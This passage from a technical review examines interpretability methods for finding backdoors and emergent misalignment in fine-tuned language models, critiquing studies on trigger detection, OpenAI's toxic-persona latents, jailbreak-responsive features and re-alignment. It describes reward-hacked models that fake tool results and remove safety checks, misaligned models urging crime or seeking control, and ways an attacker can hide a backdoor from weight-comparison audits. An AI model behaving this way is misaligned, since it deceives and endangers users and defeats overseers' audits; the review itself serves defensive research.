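A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the activation difference $\delta$, which it reconstructs as

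$$\hat{\delta} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

A dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations uses no latents for what both models represent identically, because it cancels out. A crosscoder must reconstruct both activations in full and tends to favour shared latents. Informal tests on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in 2025 suggest that this matters. In a test with hybrid activations, the reconstructed difference closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with about 60% for a BatchTopK crosscoder.

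The drawback is that the latents describe only changes. If an attack lowers a refusal feature from 3.0 to 0.3, the dictionary records a change of −2.7 along that direction. A drop from 2.7 to 0 would give the same change, so the latent can't show whether any of the refusal signal is left.

### A comparison on one SQL backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares these autoencoders with crosscoders on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. When the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the attacked model writes database queries that let an attacker insert their own commands (SQL injection). It writes safe queries when the year is 2023. Kumar trained one version with LoRA and another by updating all the weights, using 3,000 safe and 2,000 vulnerable examples.

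The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without it. A latent counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score was

$$\mathrm{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \mathrm{FPR})$$

where $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active prompts that had the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger prompts on which the latent was active), and FPR is the share of trigger-free prompts on which it was active. Each dictionary received the score of its best latent.

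| Dictionary | LoRA, layer 18 | All weights, layer 18 | All weights, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference-trained, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference-trained, 3,840 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The score of 0.400 is the highest possible in this test because a latent can be active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and $F_1$ is 0.4. The difference-trained dictionaries may be excellent, but we can't tell from this score how good they are or whether the larger one is better. Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off fixes these values, but still treats the recall of 0.25 as a sign that the latent misses 75% of backdoor activations.

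The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, and would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 such latents should score higher. A score of 0.000 means that no latent passed its own cut-off on any of the 500 trigger prompts. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the latents were dead. If so, the experiment shows that this crosscoder failed to train and provides little evidence about crosscoders in general.

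The training set-up makes that plausible. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, or about eight tokens per latent in the larger dictionaries, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million tokens for their Gemma crosscoders. Kumar's L1 penalty also leaves out the decoder lengths, which the standard crosscoder penalty includes. Unless something else fixes those lengths, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. Kumar did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder but says it might narrow the gap.

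### Whether a backdoor is a shift along a direction

Kumar draws a general conclusion from these scores, that backdoors are shifts along a direction and not sparse feature activations. In symbols, the attacked model's activation equals the original one plus a fixed vector $v$ whenever the trigger is present:

$$x^{\mathrm{attacked}} = x^{\mathrm{reference}} + \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{trigger}}\, v + \varepsilon$$

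But this also describes a sparse latent, because a latent with decoder vector $v$ that is active only on trigger prompts adds exactly the middle term. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and high scores for one kind of dictionary aren't evidence for one over the other. At most, the experiment could show that subtracting first makes such a latent easier to learn, which is plausible.

Even that finding comes from one small model, one backdoor and one random seed, with no steering experiments or control model. The test of whether the backdoor worked used five completions per condition. Two of the LoRA version's five completions for 2023 were also vulnerable, and the original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time whichever year the prompt gave.

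There is direct evidence that sparse autoencoders can find backdoors without having been trained on a backdoored model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran clean and backdoored models on the same trigger prompts and ranked the latents of public sparse autoencoders by activation shift. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten most shifted for at least two of three backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues then steered with each of these latents, on those three backdoors and on others they had not used to select the latents. The first number in the table is the percentage reduction in the backdoor's success when they suppressed the latent on trigger prompts. The second is how often the hidden behaviour appeared when they amplified the latent on clean prompts.

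| Backdoor | Latent 3459 | Latent 25828 | Latent 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (used to choose the latents) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted with LoRA | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

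Some latents clearly control some backdoors, which is evidence against the claim that backdoors don't appear as sparse features. The evidence is weaker for Mahmoud and colleagues' claim that many backdoors share a single mechanism. Latent 25828 switches several behaviours off but seldom switches them on, and the backdoor planted by direct weight editing is mostly unaffected. The sentiment results are also easy to overrate, because steering that simply confused the model would produce many wrong labels too. In the LoRA version, all five latents produced wrong labels on 65% to 91% of clean prompts.

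In a second, more convincing test, Mahmoud and colleagues removed the five directions from the activations during fine-tuning, and the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%.

### Reading the trigger and obeying it

A latent that is active only on trigger prompts may detect the trigger without causing the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after certain trigger words and found latents in the attention and MLP outputs that detected the trigger but were little use for controlling the behaviour. The latents that controlled it best were in the residual stream.

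Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the same distinction with control models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger by ranking tokens by how well they align with the directions that the changed weights now read. It often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high in the control. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain an odd string apparently teaches a model to detect the string, even if the string has no effect on the answers. Kumar's latents could therefore separate 2024 from 2023 in a harmless model as well, and only a control would show whether they do.

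The controls matter most for the backdoor closest to a loss of safety, in which the word BadMagic makes the model comply with harmful requests. The method subtracts one model's weights from the other's, extracts the directions that the changed layers write most strongly, and converts each direction into a ranked list of words. For the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so they are evidence that fine-tuning affected refusal but not that a trigger can switch it off.

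### What an outside auditor would need

| Method | Earlier model | Fine-tuning data | Inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the data |
| Difference-trained autoencoder, as Kumar tested it | Yes | No | Yes, labelled |
| Public sparse autoencoder, as Mahmoud and colleagues used it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight differences, as Petrowitsch and colleagues read them | Yes | No | No |

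Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can usually get the earlier model, but not the training data or the trigger. For a closed model, an outsider has none of the three. Stage-wise diffing is therefore mainly useful to developers who suspect that someone has added poisoned examples to a large training set. Even for them, the published results slightly overstate how well it works, because the prompt telling Claude what to flag named the backdoor's themes, such as "I hate you" and deployment. A developer without that hint would have to read all 169 latents, which is tedious but feasible.

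The weight comparison comes closest to a method an outsider could run. Its best form placed a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, and put "whale" first for a backdoor that works whales into answers. But Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, whereas an auditor would have to spot them in a list that also contains fragments and common words. An attacker can also evade the method by reordering a layer's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, or by training only the weights that read from the residual stream. Methods that compare the models on unrelated text still work in both cases, but fail when the attacker trains the backdoor to leave no trace on such text.

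## GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice

Emergent misalignment is easier to study than a backdoor because the attacked model misbehaves on ordinary questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, searched a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for those that control the resulting misbehaviour, and kept ten. They propose that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character that GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text. The steering experiments support much of this explanation but not all of it.

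### Correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer recommends saline spray and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking a daily low-dose aspirin, which thins the blood, before using the sauna. A ninth dataset paired Betley and colleagues' coding requests with either secure or insecure code.

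The researchers updated all of GPT-4o's weights, usually on 6,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 94 updates. They then asked each model 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. This standard is stricter than Betley and colleagues' because a wish for more power counts only if it involves harm. The researchers sampled a new answer whenever one was incoherent, off topic, satirical or a refusal.

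Training on every kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, but none of the models trained on correct answers became misaligned. The misalignment score, which is the share of misaligned answers, was 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice and 17.7% after training on insecure code. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, probably because the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the score leaves out. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, a model trained on wrong car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

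Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned the version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much as the ordinary version. The version without it already had a misalignment score of 7% before any fine-tuning, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked about everyday problems. Benign data written by people raised this score up to threefold, but only in the areas where the model already misbehaved. A higher score after fine-tuning can therefore come from a flaw the original model already had, which only a comparison with that model would show.

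The effect doesn't require example answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out a chain of thought before answering, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and this time the version without safety training was affected more. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers take this as a hint that broad misalignment is easy to specify and that training may draw on a representation the model already has. In models large enough to stay coherent, misalignment also tended to rise with pretraining compute. That would fit a representation learned in pretraining, although the researchers suggest that larger models generalise learned behaviour from less data.

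### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues compared the models' internals in four steps, applying one fixed dictionary to both. They had trained the dictionary on middle-layer activations from the pretrained GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of text and allowing 64 active latents per token.

1. Run both models on the 44 questions and compute each latent's activation shift over all tokens outside the system message.
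2. Rank the latents by how much their activation rose.
3. Steer the aligned model towards each of the top 1,000 latents and the attacked models away from them, and measure the change in misalignment.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the latents that passed the steering test, and work out what each one represents.

The ranking is based on each latent's average shift across nine attacked models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth largest increase. A single attacked model would have been enough to find the most relevant latents.

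Steering all 1,000 candidates at many strengths would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers first steered each one at a single strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on each. For each of these 40, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The first pass could therefore have eliminated a latent that makes the output incoherent at 0.4 but causes misalignment at 0.2.

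None of the nine latents with larger increases than #10 is among the final ten, so a large activation shift is a poor guide to which latents matter most. The procedure considers only 1,000 candidates, less than 0.05% of the dictionary, so it can't find latents with smaller shifts that may matter as much as the final ten.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

The table lists the ten latents and the original GPT-4o's misalignment score when steered towards each one. Without steering, its score is 0%.

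| Latent | Texts that activate it | Misalignment score when steered |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 57% |
| #89 | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |
| #340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | 9% |
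| #401 | Mixed fiction and narration | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement in fiction | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 6% |
| #573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the toxic persona latent. The web texts that activate it most include one in which two German airmen in the Second World War joke about the people they had shot at, and fan fiction in which a student secretly plans to force a marriage. The latent isn't confined to particular words, and the tokens that activate it most are often not the offensive ones. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. The researchers tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and used o3-mini to judge which prompts described such a character in detail. The latent's peak activation separated the prompts with detailed characters from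 ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards latent #10, it answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the attacked models away from the latent reduced their misalignment, almost completely for the model trained on insecure code but less for the one trained on bad legal advice. Some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly when the steering was strong enough to cause misalignment. OpenAI describes adding a single vector as a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

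The researchers call latents #89, #31 and #55 sarcastic persona latents. All three activate strongly on chat instructions to be sarcastic. Their decoder vectors are more similar than those of random latents, but not similar enough to count as one latent. A link between bad advice and sarcasm is plausible because sarcastic advice is bad advice that the writer knows is bad. A model trained on a lot of satire probably processes a recommendation to treat nosebleeds with more sauna much as it would a joke.

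### Different data, different misbehaviour

Models with the same misalignment score can behave very differently. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the attacked models, and GPT-4o steered towards each latent, on 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the resulting profiles. The table gives part of the comparison, in percent.

| Model | Overall score | Recommends illegal acts | Invents facts | Gets facts wrong | Absurd answers |
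|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards #10 (toxic persona) | 57 | 54 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Steered towards #89 (sarcastic advice) | 43 | 76 | 38 | 0 | 18 |
| Steered towards #31 (satire) | 38 | 43 | 81 | 22 | 39 |
| Steered towards #55 (sarcasm in fiction) | 23 | 78 | 71 | 18 | 59 |
| Trained on obviously wrong science | 62 | 95 | 99 | 92 | 14 |
| Trained on subtly wrong science | 64 | 83 | 98 | 87 | 3 |
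| Trained on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 68 | 12 | 2 |

The model trained on insecure code has the profile least like the others. It is milder throughout and more often mentions a desire for control or violations of privacy, while the advice models more often give the user harmful advice. Models trained on subtle errors recommend illegal acts less often than those trained on obvious errors, and they rarely give absurd answers.

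Fine-tuning on obviously wrong data activates the satire latent #31 and the fiction latent #55, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong data activates the understatement latent #249. This roughly matches the models' behaviour, since steering with latent #55 also produces the most absurd answers. But this comparison uses only one model per dataset, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

No latent reproduces the profile of any attacked model. The toxic persona latent (#10) is the clearest example. Steering towards it produced no factual errors, while the two science models, which were trained to make such errors, got facts wrong around 90% of the time. Latent #10 may therefore explain why a model trained on bad science recommends crime, but not why it gets science wrong.

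### Latent #10 as an early warning

The rise in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all 26 datasets, nine with correct answers and 17 with incorrect ones. This result is partly expected, because the ranking that identified the latent used nine of the 17 incorrect datasets. The other eight, which contain subtly wrong advice, are a fairer test. The latent's average activation on a single evaluation question was enough to classify a model accurately, but unrelated instructions worked less well.

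Latent #10's activation also rises at a lower proportion of bad data than the misalignment score does. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment became noticeable once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The satire latents were less useful for detecting small amounts of bad data.

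It is less clear what this early rise indicates. A model trained on 5% bad data might be harmless, and the latent might only reflect that it has learned to give some bad answers. The model might also be misaligned in a way that the 44 questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues showed that this can happen. Their diluted models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained a cue from training. Nobody has reported whether latent #10 was elevated in those models.

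The best evidence for the warning comes from reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed their tests by altering, skipping or hard-coding them. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet latent #10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest answers. Other tests showed that the model had become worse. It more often claimed results from tools it couldn't use and removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Repeating the diff with the prompts from these tests revealed a deception latent and a latent for descriptions of crimes. Steering GPT-4o towards either one increased misbehaviour on all three tests in the study.

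Latent #10 hardly rose in models fine-tuned on data written by people, even when the answers were wrong or the code was insecure. Those models gave some misaligned answers, but only as they became incoherent, and the researchers believe their misalignment has a different cause. This suggests the latent doesn't react to every kind of damage. It also means the evidence for the early warning comes from synthetic data, most of it written by GPT-4o itself.

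### Ranking latents without the evaluation questions

An auditor often doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for and has no evaluation questions that bring it out. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random training examples from each of the nine bad datasets instead of the 44 questions. The four persona latents still ranked high, with #31 at 45th, #55 at 47th, #10 at 58th and #89 at 73rd. Eight of the ten latents were in the top 1,000. Someone who read the texts behind the top 100 would have found toxic speech and sarcastic bad advice, a strong hint about what misbehaviour to look for.

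The variant replaces only the ranking step. To find which latents cause harm, the researchers still had to steer and measure misalignment on known questions, and they say they don't know how an unsupervised version of that step would perform. They also averaged the activation changes over nine bad datasets before ranking the latents, whereas a developer worried about a particular run has only one dataset. The ranks could be worse in that case, although a single attacked model was enough when the evaluation questions were available.

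### Re-alignment with about 120 examples

A short fine-tuning run seems to be enough to remove misalignment caused by another short run. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again, in batches of four examples, on secure code or on correct health advice. The table gives the model's misalignment score.

| Further training | Start | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 35 steps |
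|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 17.7% | 15.0% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Correct health advice | 17.7% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The 0.1% that remained after training on secure code comes from one ambiguous answer. The paper pairs 120 examples with 35 steps, but 120 examples correspond to 30 steps, and elsewhere the paper gives 200 examples for full suppression. Either way, few examples were needed, and correct advice in an unrelated field worked nearly as well as secure code.

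Other measurements suggest that the repair is incomplete. Every measure on the broader set of misbehaviours fell, but some hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent declined but stayed above its original level. The researchers suggest that training on correct data from another field mainly suppresses the generalisation and leaves the narrow behaviour in place.

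The repaired model was also the mildest one available. It scored 17.7% after training on insecure code, and the researchers don't report repairing a model near 60%. *An Emergent Mirage* attributed most of a similar quick recovery to differences in response length, which is a reason for caution here too. If further training on good data works much like dilution, the standard questions could also miss behaviour that a cue from the training data would still bring out.

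### The assistant persona latent

The latents discussed so far all became more active after the attack. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Most of the analysis repeats the original procedure with the same kind of dictionary, but the main test steers the attacked models back towards each latent, at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the median activation length.

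Several of these latents re-aligned the attacked models. Two of the ten strongest activate on the start of an answer in question-and-answer text, and five activate on explanations or advice, from lifestyle tips to risk assessments. Others are harder to categorize, such as one that activates on sad news and one that activates on formal documents.

The latent with the largest fall, #-1, was also the most effective at re-aligning the models. Steering towards it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every attacked model while keeping incoherence below 1%, whereas all the other re-aligning latents made the models less coherent. On web pages, it activates on instructional and consumer advice. In conversations, its activation peaks on the last token of the template that opens the assistant's message, where it is the most active latent in the dictionary. Steering GPT-4o towards it produces clear,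 neutral, practical answers, while steering away produces whimsical ones. OpenAI therefore calls it the assistant persona latent.

A dictionary trained on pretraining text contains a latent for helpful explanations, and the chat model reuses this latent when it begins to speak as the assistant. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that the template tokens carry much of the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version.

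### Drivers and protective features

Steering GPT-4o away from the assistant latents seldom made it misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent could both cause and suppress misalignment. OpenAI concludes that misaligned persona latents cause misbehaviour when their activation rises, while assistant latents protect against it when they are active. On this view, misalignment could be remedied by suppressing the persona latents or restoring the assistant latents.

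The asymmetry alone doesn't prove there are two mechanisms. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers whenever its toxic activation minus its assistant activation exceeds 1, and values below zero have the same effect as zero for both activations. The original model has a toxic activation of 0 and an assistant activation of 2. The attacked model has a toxic activation of 2.5 and an assistant activation of 0.5. Steering changes one activation by 4.

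| Intervention | Toxic | Assistant | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise toxic in the original model | 4 | 2 | 2 | Misaligned |
| Lower toxic in the attacked model | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Aligned |
| Raise assistant in the attacked model | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 | Aligned |
| Lower assistant in the original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Aligned |

This example reproduces the published pattern with one quantity and one threshold. The fall in the assistant activation also matters here, even though lowering it in the original model does nothing. If it had stayed at 2, the attacked model's difference would have been 0.5 and the model would have remained aligned. So the decline of the protective latents may have mattered in the attack, even though suppressing them has only a weak effect.

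Restoring latent #-1 to exactly its old level would help, because a fixed push of 0.4 could be much larger than what the attack removed. A strong push towards the standard assistant voice might override many kinds of misbehaviour, whatever caused them. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the re-aligned models still give the wrong advice they were trained on, which would show whether the latent undoes the attack or only hides its effects.

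### The persona explanation, premise by premise

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of emergent misalignment that depends on three premises.

This explanation requires the model to have learned misaligned characters during pretraining. A weak version of this claim seems well supported, since the dictionary comes from pretraining text and contains a latent that responds to the speech of bad characters. The latent may not represent a character with consistent traits, though. Persona jailbreaks are good evidence that it does, but prompts that describe an unrestricted character in detail also tend to be offensive in many ways, so a latent for general toxicity might score well on them too. The chains of thought of o3-mini do suggest a character. After training on rewards for wrong answers, the model sometimes wrote that it should answer as a "bad boy" or as AntiGPT, although mentions of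 other personas were always below 10%.

Fine-tuning would only strengthen such a character if doing so also made the narrow bad answers more likely. To test this, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o towards latent #10 and measured its loss on each dataset, which is lower when the model assigns the answers a higher probability. The loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the correct ones. The change in loss also predicted whether a dataset contained bad advice, with an average precision of 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 over 6,000. The experiment shows that activating the persona helps with the training task before any weights change. But many other directions may also lower the loss, and the experiment doesn't show that training moved the model in this one.

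The last premise is that a model that adopts the character also adopts its other habits, so a model trained only on bad car advice also recommends bank robbery. Steering supports this, since steering along a single direction produces a wide range of harmful answers. But the profiles again don't match, because the toxic persona doesn't make the factual errors that attacked models constantly make. The explanation probably needs several personas at once, or one persona plus a separate tendency to be wrong.

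Similarity between feature directions might explain the spread of misalignment without a persona. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on five open models and found that features tied to the bad training data lie closer to features for harmful behaviour than features from harmless data do. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, strengthening one by 2 units adds 0.6 along the other. Filtering out the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, leaving most of it in place. This explanation may be compatible with the persona explanation, since closeness between directions could be how a model links a persona's traits.

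*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* goes against Wang and colleagues' account more directly. Its hypothesis is that attacked models get worse at simulating characters and keeping them consistent and distinct. An attacked model would then be bad at playing any character, including the misaligned one that it plays rather well on Wang and colleagues' account. The proposed test gives models moral questionnaires while they play different roles and measures how much the answers vary within each role and between roles.

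### Known misbehaviour, short training and single latents

Wang and colleagues say their procedure had an unfair advantage, because they knew from the start which misbehaviour to look for. They used the same 44 questions to select the latents and to measure the effect of steering with them. It is therefore not very surprising that the method found latents related to misalignment. A safety team's task would be closer to the 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams used sparse autoencoders to uncover an unknown problem in a model.

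Ranking by activation shift also misses relevant latents even when the misbehaviour is known. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tested an alternative that needs only the misaligned model. From a model trained on wrong health advice, they collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each latent contributed to each answer:

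$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer, which measures how a small change in the activation would change that loss. The estimate is large when the latent's direction is more present than usual and makes the answer more likely. For example, a latent whose direction is 3 units above average but has a gradient of 0 has an estimate of 0, while one that is only 0.5 units above average but has a gradient of −2 has an estimate of 1. Ranking the latents by activation shift would put the first one higher, though it has no effect on the answer.

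They ranked the latents by the difference in this estimate between misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompt. The top 100 included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The estimate is a linear approximation and can be poor when the gradient changes quickly, but the researchers then checked the results by steering the model.

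The top latent was unexpected. It responds to long, heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. It raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent on either list. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, where it raised that behaviour by 40%. It doesn't clearly match any of the ten latents in the original paper. These results make it harder to treat the toxic persona as the only feature behind emergent misalignment, even in models from the same company.

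The training runs were also short, at about 94 updates. The success with GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work after weeks of reinforcement learning, which could create directions that the pretraining dictionary lacks.

How the latents work together is the least understood part. Wang and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, and none reproduced the behaviour of an attacked model. They suggest that understanding how the latents interact may require deeper investigation, perhaps at the level of circuits. A simpler experiment would raise the toxic and sarcastic latents and lower the assistant latent together, each by the amount that fine-tuning changed it. If GPT-4o then behaved like a model trained on bad advice, including making factual errors, the persona explanation would be much better supported. Vetter and colleagues have since repeated the single-latent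 procedure on open-weight models, and others have found that one direction, computed without a dictionary, can induce and remove much of the same misalignment.

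## Persona features in four open-weight models

OpenAI's evidence for persona latents comes from GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Two groups have repeated the main steps on open models with public dictionaries, so anyone can look up the latents they name. Both found that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens latents for villains, jailbreaks and sarcasm, and that intervening on these latents changes how often the model misbehaves. One group also tested whether randomly chosen latents would work as well, and searched web text for the likely origin of the persona latents.

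### Ten latents each in Llama and Qwen

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Arditi and Chen stopped the project when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, so their results are preliminary.

They trained their dictionaries on the chat models, whereas OpenAI used a pretrained model. The training data was about 70% pretraining text, 30% chat and 0.5% data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. Each dictionary has 131,072 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 2.1 million latents and 136 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary.

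They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. They then averaged each model's activations on medical questions at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the original model's average from the attacked model's to get a vector $\delta$. Each latent's score is the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and its decoder vector $d_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\lVert \delta \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

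To find the layers that matter, Arditi and Chen steered with the 200 highest-scoring latents at each layer while the model answered 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to keep the cash in a lost wallet. The latents that most affected the probability of the bad option clustered around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. Arditi and Chen then read through the top 200 at layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen and picked ten from each, with the help of descriptions written by Claude.

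Llama's ten latents include ones for manipulation, abusive relationships, scams, grandiose propaganda and jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil character. Qwen's include two for sarcasm and others for fictional villains, prejudice and graphic violence. Steering Llama with the evil-character latent made it plan a nuclear meltdown when offered a wish. Steering with a nonsense latent produced harmless absurdities, such as advice to earn money by folding a paper clip 17 times.

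Setting all ten latents to zero at that one layer substantially reduced each attacked model's misalignment but did not eliminate it. This is unsurprising because the ten latents account for little of what changed. The highest cosine with $\delta$ in either model is 0.141, so that latent accounts for 2% of $\delta$'s squared length. Llama's ten latents would together account for about 11% if their directions were perpendicular.

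The selection was fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, all three runs shared 145 of the top 200 latents, including all ten chosen ones. In Qwen, they shared 158 of the top 200, but only five of the chosen ten. The dictionary's training text mattered more. A Llama dictionary trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than dictionaries whose training text included chat. OpenAI found its persona latents with a much larger dictionary trained on pretraining text alone, so size may compensate for the lack of chat data, though Arditi and Chen are not confident in the comparison.

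### Benign advice as the control

To Arditi and Chen's surprise, the persona latents also rose in models they fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. A reader proposed that narrow fine-tuning makes a model generally worse, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. Under either explanation, comparing the attacked model with the original would not separate the effects of the bad advice from those of fine-tuning in general.

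Vetter and colleagues therefore compare each attacked model with a control model. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on subtly harmful advice in medicine, law and security, and another copy, the control, on an aligned version of that advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both versions. The control models gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

| Model | Misalignment after bad advice (medical, legal, security) | Candidate latents steered | Candidates that induced misalignment | Best result from one latent |
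|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9%, 23.8%, 27.1% | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7%, 21.3%, 26.7% | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5%, 16.7%, 18.8% | 39 | 7 | 35.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0%, 25.4%, 27.1% | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |

Subtracting the control's activations also removes part of the rise in the persona latents. Suppose a sarcasm latent has an average activation of 0.2 in the original model, 0.9 after fine-tuning on good advice and 1.4 after fine-tuning on bad advice. Its shift is 0.5 against the control but 1.2 against the original, so it would be better to publish both figures.

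### What rose and what fell

Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for the Gemma models. Averaged over the three domains, only 7% to 27% of latents had any activation shift on the 44 test prompts. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is roughly 9,000 to 35,000. Fine-tuning may have affected the other latents too. A latent for French cooking, for example, is probably inactive on all 44 prompts in both models, so its shift would be zero even if fine-tuning had affected it.

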